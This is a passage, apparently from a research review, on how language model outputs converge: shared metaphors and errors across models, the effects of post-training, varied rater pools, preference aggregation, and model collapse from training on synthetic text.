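| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |

All three models gave matching images for doubt and for language, and related images for hope. None had gone through post-training, so post-training cannot have caused this agreement. But an assistant-style opening only works if the model was trained on similar text, as OLMo 3 was in midtraining. Recent web pages also contain text by older chatbots, so some of these images may come from those chatbots rather than human writers.

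The opening text also affects how often the river appears, since a base model is more likely to write a cliché after a list of clichés. When the model was first given three well-known metaphors, 82% of its own metaphors for time used the river. After three less conventional ones, the figure was 27%, and no other image became dominant.

These experiments covered only five topics, and all the fine-tuning used one model with eight billion parameters. Fortier and colleagues did not analyse the pretraining corpora in detail. In a preliminary check, the frequency of an image in the corpus did not by itself predict which image would dominate the outputs, which agrees with the census. No one has yet traced the river metaphor to particular documents.

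### From shared favourites to shared answers

The OLMo 3 results seem to suggest the opposite, since the base model's stories were far more varied than those of the finished assistants. The two findings are compatible if pretraining mostly determines which answers a model gives most often, while post-training determines how often it gives them.

Suppose two companies' base models have learned similar habits from similar text. Each compares time to a river 40% of the time, to a thief 20% of the time, and to each of eight other things 5% of the time. If each model answers once, the chance that both use the same image is the sum of the squared shares, or 22%. If post-training then sharpens both models by squaring each share and rescaling, the river rises to 73%, the thief falls to 18%, and the eight other images share the remaining 9%. The chance of a match is now 56%, even though neither company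 has copied the other or added more river metaphors to its data.

The census offers some direct evidence for this account. Parikh took about six leading answers in each category and checked how base models ranked them. The base models already ranked the 105 models' most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1, SFT left that figure at 68% but raised the average probability of the common answer, relative to the other candidates, from 44% to 58%. The answers it generated matched the common one 23% of the time before SFT and 54% after. Part of that increase comes from learning to answer with one suitable word.

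Preference tuning can make models built on different bases answer more similarly. Qiu and colleagues compared OLMo 3 with Tülu 3, which is built on Meta's Llama 3.1. The embedding distance between the two models' answers fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after preference tuning and 0.164 after RL. The same institute post-trained both models, so similar post-training data may explain some of the convergence.

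Post-training can also change which answer is most common, so sharpening is not the whole explanation. The OLMo 3 base model most often compared time to a thief, but in samples from each later stage the model wrote about a river. Similarly, the OLMo 3.1 base model never produced the word "serendipity" in 199 attempts, but after SFT it was the top answer, at 14%. The word occurs in only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples, and some of those 395 show a made-up random-word tool returning it. Preference tuning then cut its share to 7%, and RL cut it to 2%.

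Developers can therefore influence the result without starting over with a new corpus. Two versions of DeepSeek's V3 share the same base model, but one gave the same word all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, and the other did so in seven. Their most common answers differed in 40 categories. The more varied version was among the three most unusual models in the census, though it lost some of its variety when Parikh set the temperature to zero.

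### Shared data and shared mistakes

If several companies use similar systems to choose whom to hire or lend to, they may all reject the same person. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed the component-sharing hypothesis that systems built from the same training data or underlying model tend to fail the same people.

To test it, they compared how often all the systems fail one person with how often this would happen if the failures were independent:

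H = P(every system fails the person) / (product of the systems' failure rates)

If two lenders' programs each misjudge 10% of applicants and their mistakes are independent, we would expect both to misjudge the same 1% of applicants. If both actually misjudge the same 3%, three times the expected share, H is 3. H corrects for accuracy, so two very accurate programs can still have a high score.

The data-sharing experiment used simple models trained on credit records, US census records and a dataset on law students. The models for different tasks either learned from the same people's records or each had a separate random sample from the same source. Sharing the records generally raised H, though not in every case, while average error rates hardly changed. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only group averages could miss people for whom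 every model is wrong.

The gap between the two conditions closed as the samples grew, because two large random samples from one source contain nearly the same information. Language model developers mostly draw on the same web, so two companies could use entirely different pages and still teach their models the same habits. Making the models differ would probably require different kinds of sources, or different proportions of them.

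The tests of shared models gave mixed results. Bommasani and colleagues trained programs to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Failures coincided less among programs built on CLIP than among programs trained from scratch on those photographs alone, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The researchers suspect that the programs trained from scratch had all learned the quirks of one narrow dataset, while CLIP's broader training protected against this. With text, failures coincided most when developers left the shared model unchanged and trained only a final layer on top.

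Large language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a larger leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

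On the larger leaderboard, agreement was about seven percentage points higher for models from the same company and about eight points higher for those with the same base architecture. Shared components therefore explain part of the pattern, but accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even across different companies and architectures. Another part may come from the questions, since a well-written wrong option can attract anyone who partly knows the subject. Without human answers to the same questions, it is hard to tell how much of the agreement is specific to AI.

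Later studies also found that different models make similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The human range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. Unexpected events can also raise the correlation, because they make every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

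Shared mistakes also weaken the common practice of having one model grade another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated less accurate models, because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. Developers who train on such grades could pass the judge's mistakes on to the new model.

The same study simulated hiring by having 20 models rate real CVs against job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If every firm used the same model for the same job, 75% would get none. When each firm picked one of the 20 models at random, about 20% got none, though some of them were probably unsuitable.

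More variety among the models did not help everybody. In a version where each firm could hire only one person, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because several firms wanted the same people, who could then choose among them. Employers hired the strongest candidates most reliably when each used a recent model from a different company. Those models agreed with one another more than a random selection did, but their greater accuracy more than made up for the lost variety.

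## Training on the judgements and writing of more varied people

Public preference data can come from very few people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that 115 raters made the 169,352 comparisons between answers in Anthropic's HH dataset, and that 28 of them made most of the comparisons. If preference tuning narrows a model's answers, one possible reason is that the raters are too alike. In that case, recruiting a wider range of people should restore some variety.

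### PRISM and the identity of raters

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) was an early attempt to widen the group of people who rate AI answers and to record who they are. It collected ratings from 1,500 English-speaking online workers. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that they came from 75 countries and first answered questions about their background, their values and how an AI system should behave. They then wrote their own requests and rated up to four models' answers on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Each rating is linked to a profile of the rater, so researchers can check which groups disagree.

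PRISM included two samples of 300 people that matched the UK and US censuses on age, gender and ethnicity. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, point out that more than 65% of PRISM's participants were white and that over 40% came from the UK and the US. The other 73 countries therefore averaged at most about 12 participants each.

### What people in five countries preferred

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, first surveyed 15,000 people. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India), matching the national population on age, gender, education and region, and in the US also on race. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as one for productivity tips, and chose the best of four answers to each. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers picked the other three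 by hand so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced.

Most of the answers differed along two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance and a say in public decisions.

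People's choices varied widely within each of the five countries but differed little between them. For everyday requests, a developer might therefore gain more from recruiting more varied people within each country than from adding countries.

The researchers also had 21 models answer the same requests and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the two scales. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of the people's scores lay within the region the models covered. Models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and survival values.

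The main analysis leaves out every case in which someone chose Llama's default answer, so it doesn't show that the models fail the other 59% of people. People chose the default 61% of the time in the US, 51% in France and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. The default may have been popular partly because it wasn't written to express a particular value. Including these choices moved people's scores towards self-expression, but many people in every country still leaned towards survival values, and the balance between traditional and secular-rational values hardly changed.

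### Why the candidate answers matter

Even a perfectly representative sample of raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. Suppose someone writes to a chatbot about a bereavement, and the model offers religious comfort in 5% of its answers and secular comfort in the rest. Four independent answers will include at least one religious answer 18.5% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). In the other 81.5% of cases, a religious rater has to choose among four secular answers, so their choice reflects their taste in wording or length.

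The models in the study offered little choice of values. Averaged across models, a set of four answers included at least one traditional answer 15% of the time and at least one survival-oriented answer 30% of the time. Raising the temperature did not reliably widen the choice, because it changes the wording of answers more than the values they express.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to tell one model to write all four answers together and make them "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because each answer makes another of the same kind less likely. It raised the coverage of traditional answers to 60% and of survival-oriented ones to 53%, even though the instruction didn't specify which values to include.

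To see whether this affects what a model can learn, they generated three sets of candidate answers to PRISM's requests. GPT-4o then chose among the answers as a rater who always prefers one value would, and they trained Llama models on its choices. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama after SFT and DPO. Each figure is how often GPT-4o judged the trained model's answer closer to the chosen value than the original model's. A result of 50% means training had no effect.

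| Value to learn | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, deliberately different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |

The simulated rater had the same preferences throughout, so the differences come from the candidate answers. Drawing them from 21 models, as PRISM did, helped much less than asking a single model for contrasting answers, as would be expected if the 21 models tend to say similar things.

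However, each trained model learned only one value. The experiment shows that contrasting candidates make a preference learnable, which is necessary for serving different people, but it did not make any one model's answers more varied. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that they showed the benefit only for these two scales.

They used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 requests, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can measure how much they disagree.

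Recruiting a representative group was difficult even with Meta's resources. In India, 69% of the raters were men. People over 55 struggled with the software and often needed help by video call. The instructions were in English, which excluded anyone who could not read it. About 77% of the US raters had completed a college-level education. After a second round of recruitment, the team selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it by education.

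### One reward for people who disagree

Even when the raters are varied and the candidate answers contrast, developers usually combine the judgements into a single reward. Suppose that 60 of 100 people want a secular answer about bereavement and 40 want a religious one. Each person gives an answer a reward of 1 if it is the kind they want and 0 if it is not. The average reward is 0.6 for a secular answer and 0.4 for a religious one. A model that does not know who is asking earns the most reward by always giving the secular answer. The table compares this policy with others.

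| Policy | Majority served | Minority served | Everyone, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the secular answer | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Match the 60/40 split | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Give each answer half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Find out what the person wants | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Better sampling of raters does not solve this. If an unrepresentative group had split 90/10 and a representative one splits 60/40, the best policy is the same for both. New raters affect the result only if they change which answer wins. A penalty for moving away from the earlier model leaves the minority answer some probability, though often very little. Choices between two answers also don't record how strongly people feel. If the 60% hardly mind which answer they get and the 40% are hurt by the secular one, the data look the same as if both groups cared equally.

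*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) lists several alternatives to simple averaging. Some methods, such as MaxMin-RLHF, give priority to the worst-served group. In this example, that means giving each answer half the time. Fewer people get what they want overall, but neither group always loses. Other methods learn a separate reward for each person or group. They need a record of who gave each rating, which PRISM and Community Alignment provide.

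Agarwal and colleagues tested the group approach by training a separate model for each country. They took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in the Integrated Values Survey, which has nationally representative samples in 92 countries, and used language models to turn the survey answers into about 500,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The pairs still reflected national differences. A simple classifier choosing among five countries could identify a respondent's country from the pairs 78% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

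They then used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B on one country's data at a time and compared its answers with that country's scores on nine cultural traits, taken from a separate survey of middle managers. The error fell by between 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India. Training on Community Alignment instead gave a moderate improvement for India and none for Brazil. This is not a fair test of Community Alignment, because its raters mostly judged answers to everyday requests, on which the countries had differed little.

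But the trained models remained far more alike than the countries. DPO preserved only about 18% of the variation between the national profiles in the training data, and SFT preserved 30%.

A closer match would sometimes be unwelcome too, because matching some countries' averages might require a model to support giving men a stronger right to jobs than women. The model's score for equality between men and women barely moved, and Agarwal and colleagues suspect that its existing safety training limited the change.

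### The preference for familiar text

Raters can also narrow a model's answers without disagreeing about anything. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before and to trust text that is easy to read. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters therefore favour conventional answers, a tendency they call typicality bias. They model a rater's reward as

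r = r_true + α log p₀ + noise

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and p₀ is the probability that a base model gives it, which serves as a measure of how typical it is. If α is above zero, raters reward an answer for being typical.

The researchers estimated α using HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings, and checked whether raters found the more probable answer more helpful. Raters did, and α was 0.57 when one base model supplied the probabilities and 0.65 with another.

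In the theory of preference tuning, this bias raises the base model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/τ, where τ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model. If α and τ are equal, the power is 2, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely, even if raters consider the two equally useful. The bias therefore matters most for jokes, stories and other requests with many good answers.

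The evidence for the bias is good, but it does not show how much of the narrowing the bias causes. Some of the measured α could reflect real quality, because equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and a base model may give clearer text a higher probability. Recruiting more varied raters will not remove the bias if people everywhere share it, although what feels familiar may differ between communities.

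*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a remedy that doesn't change the training data. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. The paper reports that this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. So preference tuning had made the unusual answers rare but had not removed them.

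*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a similar contrast. When models had to pick among options that should all be equally likely, more than 94% of the calls returned the same option, though the models could describe the even split correctly. The paper attributes this to instruction tuning rather than gaps in the data. A model with this fault would give one-sided answers even if it had learned every group's opinions accurately.

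### Teaching materials written by people

Raters choose among answers a model has already written, but people can write answers that no model would offer. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on human writing helps. They used 1,477 mathematics problems from an American school curriculum and 3,021 comments that 61 experienced teachers had written on students' essays.

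Six models produced much more repetitive material than people did. On one measure, Self-BLEU, which scores how many short word sequences two texts share, the models' mathematics problems scored 73% to 136% higher than the human ones. Tan and colleagues also sorted the problems by what a student has to do, such as compute a value, construct a graph or analyse someone else's mistake. About 49% of the human problems required a computation, compared with 81% of the models'.

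They then fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the human material from half of the mathematics units and essay assignments, and tested them on the other half. Fine-tuning lowered Self-BLEU by 12.6% and embedding similarity by 20.6% on average. The outputs were still more alike than the human ones, by 78.3% on Self-BLEU and 30.0% on embedding similarity.

Training made the wording of the models' mathematics problems more varied but barely changed the kinds of problem. Computing and constructing made up 96% of the problems both before and after training, and the other seven types shared the remaining 4%.

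Similarity scores could also overstate the quality of the writing. After SFT, Qwen's essay comments had an average embedding similarity of 0.249, almost the same as the teachers' 0.246. But the fine-tuned models repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often as teachers did, and relied on stock questions such as "Why is this relevant?" About a quarter of the models' comments were inaccurate, irrelevant or otherwise unacceptable.

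DPO did no better. Each pair compared a human text with a model's text. For the essay comments, the two differed so much in style that the model could tell them apart almost at once, without learning anything about teaching.

Tan and colleagues also asked models for 20 answers at once, with either stated probabilities or diverse values. In the two strongest models, this reduced Self-BLEU by 33.6%, more than SFT did in the small models. In mathematics, though, a quarter to a half of that gain came from changes to names, numbers and variables. The share of problems that ask for computation fell to 64%, but problems that ask students to analyse reasoning or connect ideas stayed as rare as before.

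Even if the generated problems matched the human-written ones perfectly, about half would be computations. A developer who wants students to do more analysis would need to include more analysis problems in the training data than teachers currently write, aiming to cover the range of problem types rather than reproduce their current proportions.

### How much human data is enough

The teaching results do not show that SFT must leave a model too uniform. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measured variety by the chance that two answers to the same question match. If people split evenly between two options, two random respondents give the same answer 50% of the time. If a model gives one option 90% of the time, two of its answers match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and the ratio of the model's figure to the human figure is 1.64. A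 ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's.

Researchers fine-tuned four small models on answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough human answers all four came close to 1 on every survey. For solutions to programming problems, some models started out more varied than people and others less varied, and training moved both towards the human level.

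Skobelev and colleagues also proved that the gap in variety is at most the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the human ones. So the gap has to close as SFT brings the probabilities closer. The teaching models may therefore have had too few examples, or examples too unlike the units Tan and colleagues tested them on.

However, a model's answers can be as varied as people's and still not reflect their opinions. If 80% of people answer yes to a question and a model answers no 80% of the time, two people's answers have a 68% chance of matching, as do two of the model's, so the ratio is 1.

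In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to give each answer to a question as often as people do, which is called distributional alignment. Jo used 1,506 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's American surveys and rewarded the model for reproducing the percentage of people who chose each answer. On one question, for example, 53.8% of people called raising education spending a top priority and 3.9% opposed it.

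The match carried over to questions left out of training. The average earth mover's distance between the model's answers and people's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Using the best single temperature for all questions lowered the distance only to 0.17, because changing the temperature cannot correct a wrong ranking of the options. Training on one topic nearly always improved the match on others, especially related ones. For example, training on questions about politics improved the match on questions about trust in institutions.

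Open questions were much harder. Jo also trained the model on *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess what 100 people said when asked, for example, to name something people read besides books. Here the measure runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. On unseen questions, the average improved by only 0.07, to 0.67, and the model gave none of the people's answers for about a fifth of the questions.

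Training also had side effects. After training on the opinion surveys, the model did worse on a test of general knowledge, perhaps because the surveys and the test both used lettered options. After training on *Family Feud*, it did better on that test but became worse at creative writing. About one story in three broke off early, and stories about a girl in a village became more common. The trained model told a wider variety of jokes than the original, which had told mostly one type, but it consistently stopped before the punchline.

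## Training on text written by other models

Human writing is expensive to collect, so developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. For example, most of the answers used to train OLMo 3 Think came from two other models. The web pages used for pretraining also contain more and more model-written text. If each model writes part of the training data for the next one, small losses of variety can add up. Researchers call the resulting decline **model collapse**.

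### How rare items disappear

Suppose 1% of the recipes in a corpus are for a certain regional dish. A model learns the proportions perfectly and writes 100 recipes, and the next model learns only from those. The chance that none of the 100 is for the dish is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the second model has no examples of the dish and never writes a recipe for it, so a third model trained only on the second's output won't learn it either.

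The dish can also gain share by chance. It has a 26% probability of appearing at least twice among the 100 recipes, and over many repetitions its average share stays at 1%. A later generation can reverse a gain, but the dish cannot return once it disappears. The chance that it has disappeared is 53% after two generations and keeps rising. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) show in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that a chain like this always ends with a single surviving item, and that each item's chance of being the survivor equals its original share. Because the dish started at 1%, it has a 99% chance of eventually disappearing.

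A larger sample of 1,000 recipes will almost certainly include the dish, but will miss a rarer one with a share of 0.1% about 37% of the time.

Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare items early collapse. In late collapse, the output barely resembles the original data and often varies very little. They regard sampling error as the main cause and add two others: a model may be too simple to represent the data, and the training procedure may not find the best fit.

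Sampling at a low temperature causes a further loss, which a larger sample does not prevent. At a temperature of 0.6, an answer's share falls from 10% to 2.5% in the first model's output. If the next model learns from that output and writes at the same temperature, the share falls to 0.2%.

### First demonstrations

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it continue each passage, and fine-tuned the next model on the continuations. Later models wrote more and more text that the first model was likely to produce, along with some strange text it would never have produced. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

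The models also became worse at predicting real Wikipedia text, but they declined only slightly when each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original articles. The software searched for likely continuations instead of drawing them at random, so the experiment probably combined sampling error with sharpening like that caused by a low temperature.

In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) measured how variety changes when models are trained on other models' text. They fine-tuned a somewhat larger OPT model on news summaries, scientific abstracts or stories written by people, then trained five more generations, each only on its predecessor's output. The table gives their scores for three kinds of variety. The word score is the percentage of three-word sequences that are distinct, and the other two are based on average distances between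 sentences. Higher scores mean more variety.

| Task | Writer | Words | Grammar | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | People | 81.1 | 3.17 | 46.6 |
| | First model | 68.5 | 1.65 | 47.2 |
| | Sixth model | 49.2 | 0.82 | 46.6 |
| Scientific abstracts | People | 75.0 | 4.52 | 40.4 |
| | First model | 48.3 | 3.80 | 39.4 |
| | Sixth model | 29.5 | 4.10 | 37.1 |
| Stories | People | 70.6 | 4.84 | 43.7 |
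| | First model | 44.2 | 4.23 | 41.4 |
| | Sixth model | 38.6 | 1.96 | 42.5 |

The variety of words fell in all three tasks, but the variety of meaning hardly changed. In the stories, about four-fifths of the fall in word variety had already happened in the first model, which was trained only on human writing. Training on model-written stories accounted for the rest, though it had a much larger effect on grammar.

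Guo and colleagues conclude that variety declines most in creative tasks. However, they used different sampling settings for each task, with nearly deterministic ones for the news summaries, so the tasks are hard to compare.

In the story experiment, adding fresh human stories to each generation, so that they made up about a fifth of the training data, slowed the decline only slightly. Discarding the 20% of model-written texts that a program rated least grammatical sped it up, probably because such filters favour common phrasing. A developer who filters synthetic data to improve its quality may therefore reduce its variety.

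### Keeping the human data

In most of these experiments, each new dataset replaced the old one. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that this is unrealistic, because old web pages mostly stay online when new ones appear. They trained small language models from scratch on short children's stories. In one version, each generation's output replaced the previous data. In the other, it was added to all the earlier data, including the original stories.

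With replacement, the models became steadily worse at predicting the original kind of story. With accumulation, they stayed as good or improved slightly. Accumulation also gives later models more data, so as a control, the researchers trained models on a purely synthetic dataset that grew at the same rate. Those models still got worse, though more slowly, which suggests that keeping the original stories helped. However, the "real" stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they were probably already more uniform than human writing.

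A simple mathematical model explains the difference. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider a series of linear regressions, each fitted to data that the previous one generated. If the first generation adds one unit of error and each dataset replaces the last, every later generation adds another unit, making ten units after ten generations. If the data accumulate, the newest data are only 1/i of the total in generation i, and they add only 1/i² units of error:

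1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … ≤ π²/6 ≈ 1.64

The total is 1.55 after ten generations and levels off at about 1.64. In the control, where the dataset grows but is purely synthetic, generation i adds 1/i units, so the total reaches 2.9 after ten generations and keeps growing without limit.

With accumulation, the 100 human recipes in the example stay in the data. If the first model doesn't produce a recipe for the regional dish, the dish's share drops from 1% to 0.5% instead of to zero, and a later model can still produce one. If no model does, the share will keep shrinking.

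Gerstgrasser and colleagues got a similar result when they repeated the experiment with photographs of celebrities' faces. Accumulation greatly slowed the rise in error but did not stop it. The generated faces were still of both men and women, but they no longer seemed to have glasses or other accessories.

### The dispute in 2026

Part of the dispute over model collapse is about how to define it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) read 28 papers for *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* and found eight definitions, including any rise in error, error that grows without limit, and the loss of rare data. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw evidence against collapse because the error had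 stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the accumulation study, argue that web-scale training will not make future models useless. In the simple sampling model, the expected number of generations until one item is left is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the original data. With a dataset as large as the public web, developers could train trillions of successive models before reaching that point. But rare items disappear much sooner, and the researchers expect some rare data to be lost in practice too. They don't know how much or how quickly, and they warn that the loss may affect minority groups most.

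*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues against judging the danger by averages over many chains of models, because a developer trains only one chain. In the recipe example, the dish's average share stays at 1% even though the dish disappears from most chains.

Work from 2026 mostly supports keeping human data but adds conditions. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and that a high enough share of real data is critical for stability. In an example from *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), which deals with a common type of image generator, errors kept building up when only 10% of each generation's data was fresh and real. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that even accumulation prevents collapse only under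 certain mathematical conditions.

Researchers also disagree about what to compare a model with when judging whether it has collapsed. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. This test is stricter than checking whether errors grow forever. The errors of a model trained on accumulated data could stay limited, and the model could still count as collapsed by this definition.

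According to *SynthSentry* (2026), the proposed remedies assume that the developer controls the training loop, knows which model produced the synthetic data, or has labels for the data. Someone who collects web pages may have none of these advantages. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the leading developers already hold large collections of older human text, but those collections contain nothing about later events.

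### One source model or several

If one model's text has too little variety, a developer could combine synthetic data from several models. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) tested this in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* using Dolly, a set of about 15,000 requests with human-written answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on the human answers, on Llama's own answers, or on a mixture of answers from Llama and three other models of similar size.

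The table shows how far the fine-tuned models had moved from their earlier behavior, measured by the perplexity of each version's answers according to the original Llama model. Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average penalty per token, and a higher figure means that the answers were less predictable to the original model.

| Fine-tuning data | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
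|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| Llama's own answers | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Answers from four models | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| Human answers | 2.68 | 2.41 |

Training on Llama's own answers made its output slightly more predictable, and training on answers from four models reversed this. The mixture also made both models better at predicting human answers than they were before fine-tuning. But the improvement in the table is small. Compared with training on Llama's own answers, training on the mixture moved the output only about 9% of the way towards that of a model trained on human answers. The number of sources also had little effect on variety of meaning, as one might expect if different models tend to give similar answers.

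The source of the data also affected how the models judged text. When choosing the better of two news summaries, the original 8-billion-parameter Llama favoured its own, with a bias score of 0.258, where zero means no preference. The score fell to 0.193 after training on its own answers, 0.159 after training on the mixture and −0.013 after training on human answers. If developers used a model with this bias to select training data, it would tend to keep text like its own.

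The experiment covered only one round of fine-tuning and trained only a small set of added parameters. It also can't isolate the effect of the number of sources, because the four models differ in style and in their own post-training. The single source was usually Llama itself, so some of the benefit may come from training on answers from any other model. Fine-tuning Llama on the answers of just one of the other models would help separate the two explanations.

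### Dividing the data among several models

Variety among models may matter more when they keep training on one another's output. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) split 800,000 tokens of Wikipedia text at random among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. Each copy trained on its share and then generated continuations of text passages. The researchers shuffled all the continuations, divided them equally among the copies and trained the copies again, for ten rounds in total. They averaged the copies' perplexity on real Wikipedia text.

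With 16 copies, each learned from only about 50,000 tokens, so the group started out much worse than a single model trained on all the data. But the single model got worse quickly, while the group of 16 improved over time. The best number of models therefore depended on how many rounds were averaged. For OPT-125M, one model was best over the first three rounds and four were best over all ten. For GPT-2, one model was best over only the first two rounds, and four were again best over all ten.

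When each model had about 350 million parameters, using 16 models worked best over ten rounds. Since 16 was the largest number tested, the best number may be higher. Replacing 10% of the synthetic text with real text in every round helped the single model most, but barely changed the best number of models.

Hodel and West suggest two reasons for the benefit. Models trained on different texts can give each other information they would not get from their own output. Splitting the data also means each model trains on less of it, which helps once the data are poor. To test the first explanation, they compared two models trained on different parts of the corpus with two trained on the same part, keeping the amount of data per model equal. The pair with different data did better in every round. Increasing the number of similar models did not prevent collapse.

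A developer with additional data sources could therefore get the benefit without giving each model less data. But splitting a web-sized corpus at random might not work, because large random samples from one source contain nearly the same information. Hodel and West also replaced all or most of the data in every round. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which is only indirectly related to how much knowledge it contains.

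### Which human data slow the drift

The human text at the start of a chain of models also affects how quickly the output changes. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with one to two billion parameters on Twitter and Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs. After each of 20 generations, they added new model-written and human texts to a growing pool and trained the next generation on texts from it.

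For one set of tweets, quality and variety hardly changed when a sixteenth of the added texts were synthetic. Both fell further at an eighth and a quarter, then levelled off at about a half. They fell less in other collections, so no single safe proportion applies to all text.

To find out why, Kovač and colleagues divided four collections into 800 clusters of similar texts and ran two chains on each. Clusters with better-written texts generally lost less quality and less variety of meaning. Clusters with more varied words lost more of both. Clusters whose original texts varied more in meaning tended to lose less quality overall, and in several of the separate collections they also tended to lose less variety. More diverse data could therefore slow or speed up the drift, depending on whether the texts vary in content or only in wording.

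These are correlations, and varied wording could be a sign of something else that a small model learns badly, such as misspellings and usernames. To find out, a developer would need to change the wording of the same texts and run the chains again.

Good data from one source also did little to prevent losses in the others. In 200 further chains, the models learned from all three websites at once and then wrote texts in the style of each. Of the 21 significant links between the original data and later losses, only three connected one website's data to another's losses. Adding excellent Wikipedia articles to a corpus would therefore probably not prevent a decline in model-written Reddit posts.

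### Political and social bias over generations

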